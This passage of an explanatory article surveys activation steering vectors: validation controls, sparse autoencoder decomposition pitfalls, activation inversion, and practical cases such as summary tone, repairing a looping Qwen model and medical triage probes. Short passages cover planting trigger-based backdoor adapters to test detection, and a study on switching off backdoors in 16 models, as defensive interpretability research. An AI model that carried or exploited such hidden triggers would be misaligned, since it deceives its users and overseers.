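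The table shows how far each edit moved the model towards the right answer. A score of 1 means the edit had the same effect as copying the final token's activation from the correct prompt into the steered layer and every later layer.

| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt, at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
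| Steering vector, as long as the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Steering vector, at its usual length | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Three related vectors of that same length | 0.61 to 0.67 | 0.09 at most |
| Random vector of that same length | 0.18 | 0.09 at most |

The correct and shuffled prompts produce only slightly different activations at the steered layer. The steering vector is 77 times as long as the difference between them in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and it stops working when the researchers shrink it to the length of that difference. So it evidently doesn't work by recreating the activation the model would have had on the correct prompt.

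Comparing the vector for the task with others of equal length tests whether its direction matters. In Llama, only the vector for the task had much effect, but in Qwen, three other vectors worked at least as well. Two of these came from the difference between correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, so their success is not very surprising. The third was the function vector for a different task. Without that comparison, a score of 0.54 would have looked like good evidence that the vector for the task represents the past tense.

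In another test, Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but gave the answers new labels. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the vector's effect didn't reverse. Part of it still favoured the same literal label, so the vector doesn't simply represent "the correct answer". Like the coffin prompt, this test distinguishes two interpretations of a vector that both fit its effect on ordinary inputs.

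The study covers one task and one layer per model, and the researchers chose that layer because steering worked well there. They copied only the final token's activation at that layer. This may have failed because later layers could still read the shuffled examples at earlier tokens. The model may well spread its natural state for the task over several tokens or layers. The steering vectors' lengths may also be unusual. A difference-in-means vector at strength 1 adds the average natural difference, so its strength is already a rough measure of how unnatural the edit is.

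### Decomposing a vector with a sparse autoencoder

A developer with a steering vector and an SAE for the same layer could run the vector through the SAE's encoder and read the labels of the features that activate. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* tried this on a corrigibility vector for Gemma 2 2B and on a vector of zeros. The same feature had the highest value for both, 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zeros. The second-highest feature was also the same, at 36.3 and 35.9. A vector of zeros has no content, so the corrigibility vector's list of features contained almost no information about corrigibility.

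The cause is the constant $b_i$ that the encoder adds for each feature. In the difference between two average readings, taken before the ReLU, the constants cancel:

$$(e_i \cdot \mu^+ + b_i) - (e_i \cdot \mu^- + b_i) = e_i \cdot v.$$

Encoding $v$ itself gives $e_i \cdot v + b_i$, which adds the constant $b_i$ back. For the feature at the top of both lists, $b_i$ is about 86. The constant offsets a component that all ordinary activations share. Subtraction removes that component from a steering vector, and making the vector longer doesn't restore it.

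Replacing negative readings with zero also hides a lot of information. Among features that were active on either group of examples, 51% were more active on the negative ones. A hidden negative reading can also show up as a positive reading for a different feature. One feature was active mainly on answers that reject correction, so the corrigibility vector points away from it. Another feature, which was rarely active on any of the examples, points in nearly the opposite direction to the first (cosine similarity −0.82). The SAE's decomposition therefore included the second feature, although the vector's real effect was to remove the first.

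Encoding the examples before subtracting them, as Soo and colleagues do in FGAA, avoids both problems, but the result then includes the SAE's errors on both groups.

These problems complicate a negative result in Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation*. Across 950 concepts, four ways of making vectors and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the feature for the steered concept was among a vector's top 20 features in at most 0.4% of cases. The figure could be this low because the vectors lack the concepts they are named after, because the decomposition is faulty, or because the feature labels are inaccurate, which Wu and colleagues found to be common. The result is a good reason not to trust such decompositions, but weaker evidence that the vectors lack the concepts.

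### Turning a vector into text

A more direct approach is to look at what the steered model writes. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) gives an LLM judge a model's steered and unsteered replies to the same set of general instructions, and the judge names the concept that seems to explain the differences. The procedure uses only the middle of three steering strengths, so the name may not fit the other two.

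Other methods interpret the vector without steering. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system with two trained copies of a model. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The pair is rewarded when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so training needs no labelled examples.

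A description can help rebuild an activation and still be false. In one case, the system described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it didn't. People can catch such errors by checking the original text, but a steering vector has no original text to check. Anthropic recommends looking for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and confirming them with another method. The system also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, which takes too much compute for every token of a long transcript but is practical for a single steering vector.

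Activation inversion produces something easier to verify. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) defines it as recovering the information in an activation as a piece of text. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* extends the idea to any direction. It trains a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write a text $x$ that scores highly on

$$s(v, x) = \max_t\, \cos\big(v,\, h_t(x)\big),$$

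where $h_t(x)$ is the original model's activation at token $t$. Anyone can run the original model on the text and confirm that it produces an activation close to $v$.

To compare several sources of text, the researchers had the LLM judge pick each vector's concept from ten candidates:

| Text that the judge reads | 334 difference-in-means vectors | 119 trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Generated examples | 96% | 84% |
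| Natural language autoencoder | 93% | 86% |
| Best matches in 10 million tokens of web text | 61% | 51% |
| Replies from the steered model | 86% | 87% |

Generated examples and autoencoder descriptions did about equally well, though the examples were a quarter as long. Both did much better than searching web text. For the averaged vectors, the generated examples revealed the concept more often than the steered model's replies did. Some of those vectors apparently point to a concept without reliably producing it, at least at the strength used. The trained vectors had no such gap, which makes sense because they are trained to change the output.

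A text that activates a direction is only evidence about what the direction detects. Directions with a known effect allow a better test of whether the text also reveals what the direction does. The researchers fine-tuned 48 small adapters, each of which writes along one direction to make the model produce certain words after a trigger. After "Norway", for example, the model would write "rage, hate, destroy". When the trigger was a topic (32 adapters), 85% of the texts generated from the direction contained at least one of the planted words. When it was a three-digit code (16 adapters), only 21% did. The method can therefore reveal an effect without being given a description of it, but a text with nothing suspicious in it doesn't rule out such an effect.

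The generated examples also tend to be too alike. When an LLM described each SAE feature from these examples, its descriptions covered only 38% of the held-out passages that activate the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions written from web text. For 6.5% of features, none of 64 attempts produced a text that activated the feature.

### A checklist of controls

A vector that fails some of these checks may still be useful, but a developer should then describe it by its measured effects rather than by a concept.

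1. **Write down the expected results first.** Include prompts on which another plausible reading of the vector would give a different result, such as a funeral for a coffee feature.
2. **Steer at several strengths in both directions.** Read some replies at each strength, and measure repeated phrases and variety of vocabulary as well as obvious loops. Record the range over which the label holds.
3. **Compare the vector's length with the natural difference.** Measure how far activations differ between real examples with and without the behaviour, and try the vector at that length too.
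4. **Add random vectors of the same length.** If the steering vector were no better than a random one, it would beat all of 19 random vectors only one time in 20.
5. **Add vectors for other concepts at the same length.** This is the harder test, and the Qwen vector for the past tense failed it after beating a random vector.
6. **Try an unrelated task, such as a recipe.** Repeat this with every combination of vectors that will run together, since separate tests don't cover the combination.
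7. **Rebuild the vector from new examples by a different writer.** Compare the two vectors by their effects, because their directions can differ in ways that don't matter.
8. **Run a zero vector through any SAE decomposition.** Disregard features that appear for the zero vector as well, and encode the examples before subtracting them.
9. **Mix up the descriptions.** Have a judge who doesn't know the labels match descriptions or generated texts to vectors, with some from the wrong vectors among them. Then steer with the vector to see whether the description fits the output.

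## Choosing a method for a practical task

Steering is worth trying when a developer runs the model themselves, wants to change a broad property of its text by an adjustable amount, and has found that a prompt doesn't change it enough. Few documented cases meet all three conditions. In several others, steering worked, but a prompt, a setting or a few minutes of training would have worked about as well.

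### Changing the tone of a summary

One summary can be more positive or simpler than another and still report the same facts, so summaries are a good test of adjustable control. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers built difference-in-means vectors from 100 pairs of texts per property, and compared them with prompts that asked for the same change. These are the results for the smallest Llama on news articles, where a higher score means more positive or more focused on the chosen topic:

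| | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| Prompt asking for more | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Steering at strength 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Steering at strength 2 | 0.79 | 0.25 |

The vector roughly matched the prompt at strength 1 and had a much larger effect at strength 2. For readability, however, prompting was more effective. Asking for simple language lowered the complexity score from 6.0 to 5.0, while steering at strength 2 lowered it only to 5.4. On larger models, prompting and steering were about equally strong.

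Above strength 2, every model's summaries got much worse. The models first invented facts that matched the vector's intended effect, such as good news that wasn't in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated the same few words. A sentiment classifier scores invented good news as highly as real good news, so some of the measured control may have come from false statements. Prompting had almost no effect on quality.

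Combining a prompt with a weak vector worked best. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a prompt plus a vector at strength 0.5 shifted sentiment about as far as the vector alone at strength 1.5. At equal strength, the combination damaged the text more than the vector alone, but it needed much less strength for the same effect.

Braun and colleagues also tried switching the vector off at any token whose activation was already further in the vector's direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the control, so part of the benefit may just come from steering less.

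Difference-in-means vectors did better in these results than in AxBench, probably because of the task. Sentiment affects nearly every sentence, so adding the same vector at every token suits it. The researchers still recommend prompting when the instructions are specific.

### Tracking character traits

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) are difference-in-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the procedure needs only a written description of the trait, from which it generates the contrasting examples. Subtracting the vector from the model's activations suppresses the trait, which could help when fine-tuning has accidentally changed the model's character.

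The same vector can track a trait without editing anything. For a persona vector $v$ and an activation $h_t$, the reading is

$$m_t = \frac{h_t \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

If the average reading rises during a conversation, or from one version of a model to the next, the developer has a reason to look at the replies. Monitoring is probably a better use of an averaged vector than steering, because such vectors detect concepts much better than they steer, and taking a reading can't damage the text. But the reading also rises for anything else the vector encodes, so a "formality" monitor built from business letters would also give high readings on invoices. It would therefore be a mistake to correct the model automatically whenever the reading rises.

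### Repairing a model that repeats itself

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small reasoning model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen's maths without gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%.

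The announcement presented this as a language model editing weights directly, but the procedure will look familiar. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains that Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one version reasoning productively and the other looping. It averaged the activations for each kind and took the normalised difference, $u$. It then edited the output vectors $w_j$ of selected neurons in layers 15 and 19:

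$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this projects the looping direction out of the neuron's output. Astra chose $\alpha = 6$, so a neuron that used to add $a$ units of looping now adds $-5a$. If $v_j = -\alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)$ for the edited neurons and zero for the rest, the total change to the residual stream is

$$x \leftarrow x + (v \cdot a)\,u,$$

where $a$ is the list of neuron activations at the current token. The direction is fixed and the strength depends on the context, much like the gated vectors that researchers train for steering. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026), an analysis from the University of California, San Diego, makes this equivalence explicit. Its researchers improved the edit further by training the part that sets the strength.

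The direction clearly mattered, since accuracy on practice problems was about 9% without an edit, 12.5% with a random direction and 55% with the final edit. Finding $u$ took Astra 15 minutes, and choosing the neurons and strengths took about eight hours. Barry replaced that search with a linear program, an optimisation that finds the smallest $v$ that pushes looping tokens by at least a set amount and barely moves productive ones. The resulting edit scored 51.7%, against 50.9% for Astra's in the same test, and changed an eighth as many weights.

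However, users can also get more correct maths answers by turning off the model's thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers. Syed's *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that the unedited model scored 41.0% with this mode off, and Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites another run that scored 44 to 52%. Most of the sixfold gain therefore came from removing a problem that users could have avoided by changing this setting. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the maths score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

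Syed also made the missing comparison with training. Fine-tuning only 1,398 weights on the model's own correct answers took a few minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples were enough. A closely related trained edit worked almost like a constant steering vector. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model instead raised its score on 96 problems from 11.5% to 45.8%, compared with 42.7% for the edited weights.

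Which edit is better depends on how long the model may think. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. With 32,768 tokens, Astra's was ahead, and a combination did best:

| Edit | Finished and correct | Ran out of tokens | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Trained, 139,750 weights | 45.6% | 16.2% | 7,501 |
| Trained, at half strength | 46.7% | 42.9% | 16,230 |
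| Astra's plus trained at half strength | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |

Syed compared several strengths on the test problems themselves, so 62.2% is probably a little high. But the combination also scored 59.8% at quarter strength, so the gain doesn't depend on one setting. This is the best case here for steering on a practical task, because the problem was a single persistent habit, the model already had the ability, and a program could check the answers.

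### Keeping regular expressions out of code

SAE features beat simple baselines on one practical task in December 2024. The goal was to stop Llama 3.1 8B from using regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text) when it wrote Python. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks says the features did better because examples that isolated the behaviour were hard to collect, and because the features had fewer side effects than the alternatives.

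The first reason is plausible because code with regular expressions mostly processes text, so a vector averaged from it would probably also push the model away from ordinary text processing. An SAE may already have separated regular expressions from text processing. Marks suspects, though, that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could have made good enough examples. If so, the SAE's advantage would be smaller.

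The developer could also use a program to detect regular expressions, then reject the code and have the model try again. But by the time a regular expression appears, the model may have left out an import or variable that another solution needs, so it would have to rewrite the whole block.

A later result also favours features, but less clearly. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, SAE steering was better than a difference-in-means vector at making a model solve maths problems step by step. The effect resembled adding one more guiding token to the prompt, which suggests changing the prompt before trying steering.

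### When the information is there but steering can't use it

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer can fix a model's mistakes in medical triage by finding the right answer in its activations and strengthening it. The test used 400 patient messages and case descriptions, of which 144 described a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of these 144. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that a random hazardous case ranks above a random harmless one.

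Steering recovered few of the 79 missed hazards. Clamping 20 SAE features associated with hazards corrected none of them. Adding a vector computed from the difference between detected and missed cases corrected 19 at the highest strength, but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses. At a lower strength, it corrected 5 and lost 5, which was no better than steering in a random direction.

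Basu and colleagues conclude that the model contains information about the hazards but fails to act on it. I find their evidence that steering failed more convincing than their estimate of the gap between the model's internal information and its output.

 

A single doctor wrote 92% of the study's hazardous cases, while 73% of the harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only where a text came from would therefore reach an AUROC of about 83%. A hazard also counted as flagged only if the reply contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". A broader list raised the share of flagged hazards from 45% to 73%, so about half of the apparent misses were probably due to wording. The steering vector may partly encode that wording too.

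The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only 62,662 tokens, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, so its activations were not very sparse. They also report that the edit changed no outputs. The edit may not have reached the model properly, since replacing an activation with an imperfect reconstruction would normally change at least some of the text. They suggest instead that later layers compensated for the edit.

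*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar failure in trying to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A direction from a probe that detects such backdoors worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

In cases like these, a developer can use the probe as a detector without steering the model. Basu and colleagues suggest using it to flag risky cases for a person to review. Goodfire has similarly used SAE features to find personal data in text.

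### What decides the choice

Most people can't steer a model because they use it through a text interface, without access to its activations. The companies that build models could steer them, but Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, thinks they train a model instead when they want it to behave differently. He thinks Anthropic studies steering mostly for interpretability and safety research, and Anthropic's published tests of its bias features fit that description. Steering is therefore mainly an option for people who run open models.

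Someone who can change the weights has another adjustable method. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another copy towards its opposite. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ for the two copies, the edit is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta_+ - \theta_-).$$

The paper reports that this method often carries over to new situations better than activation steering before it damages general abilities. It requires two small training runs, and changing $\alpha$ means changing the weights again.

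The table gives a starting point for each situation:

| Situation | Try first | Role for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Text interface only | Prompt | None |
| Open model, no examples | Prompt | A feature or neuron, once tests confirm its effect |
| Open model, about 150 matched pairs, need for a slider | Prompt | A weak averaged vector added to the prompt |
| Permanent change wanted, training possible | Fine-tuning | A trained vector, if users must be able to switch it off |
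| Side effects are costly | Prompt, or a detector and a human reviewer | Only after tests on related behaviour and jailbreaks |
| Someone has to explain the edit | Prompt | A feature whose label has survived tests at the strength in use |

SAE features rank below prompts in the last row, even though explanation is their main attraction, because a feature's label is a guess about what a direction represents, while anyone can read a prompt. Features are more useful for finding out what a model responds to than for justifying an edit to a customer.

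### A formality slider, from start to finish

Suppose a company runs an open model with 8 billion parameters in an app that writes personal letters. The company wants a slider with five levels of formality, for anything from a birthday message to a letter of condolence. The numbers below are invented, but the procedure would work for a real app.

The developer sets two requirements before testing. First, readers who compare the same letter at the top two formality levels must pick the higher one as more formal at least 75% of the time. Second, steering can add invented facts, such as a visit that never happened, to at most 2% more letters than prompting does, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

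The developer starts with five prompts. If they meet the first requirement, the project needs no steering. The prompts produce clearly distinct levels up to level four, but readers pick level five over level four only 52% of the time. This is a reasonable case for steering, because the property is broad, the model already writes formal letters, and the prompts did not produce a distinct fifth level.

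Next, the developer writes 150 pairs of requests that differ only in the formality they ask for. The pairs cover birthdays, illness, travel and complaints so that the vector doesn't pick up business content. The vector is the average difference between the activations for the two requests in each pair, measured at the end of the prompt. The developer uses separate letters to choose a layer, then adds the vector to the level-five prompt and tests three strengths on 400 requests.

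If steering adds an invented fact to $b$ letters and removes one from $c$ letters out of $n$, the change and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

At full strength, $b = 14$ and $c = 2$, so $d$ is 3 percentage points with a standard error of about 1. The upper end of the interval is $3 + 1.96 \times 0.99 \approx 4.9$ points. The full results are:

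| Strength | Level five judged more formal | Extra letters with invented facts | Upper end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (prompt only) | 52% | – | – |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 0.75 | 73% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 85% | 3.0 points | 4.9 points |

Strength 0.5, the only one that is safe enough, is too weak, and the model invents too much at the only strength that is strong enough, so the developer should stop trying to use this vector. Testing more strengths on the same 400 letters would mostly increase the chance of passing by luck. If strength 0.5 had reached 75%, the developer would have frozen that setting and tested it once on new letters, along with a random vector of the same length and a check on harmful requests.

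The company can then offer four levels with prompts alone, or fine-tune the model on letters written at all five. Training a steering vector would take much the same letters as fine-tuning, so it makes sense only if the company wants to keep the model's weights unchanged.
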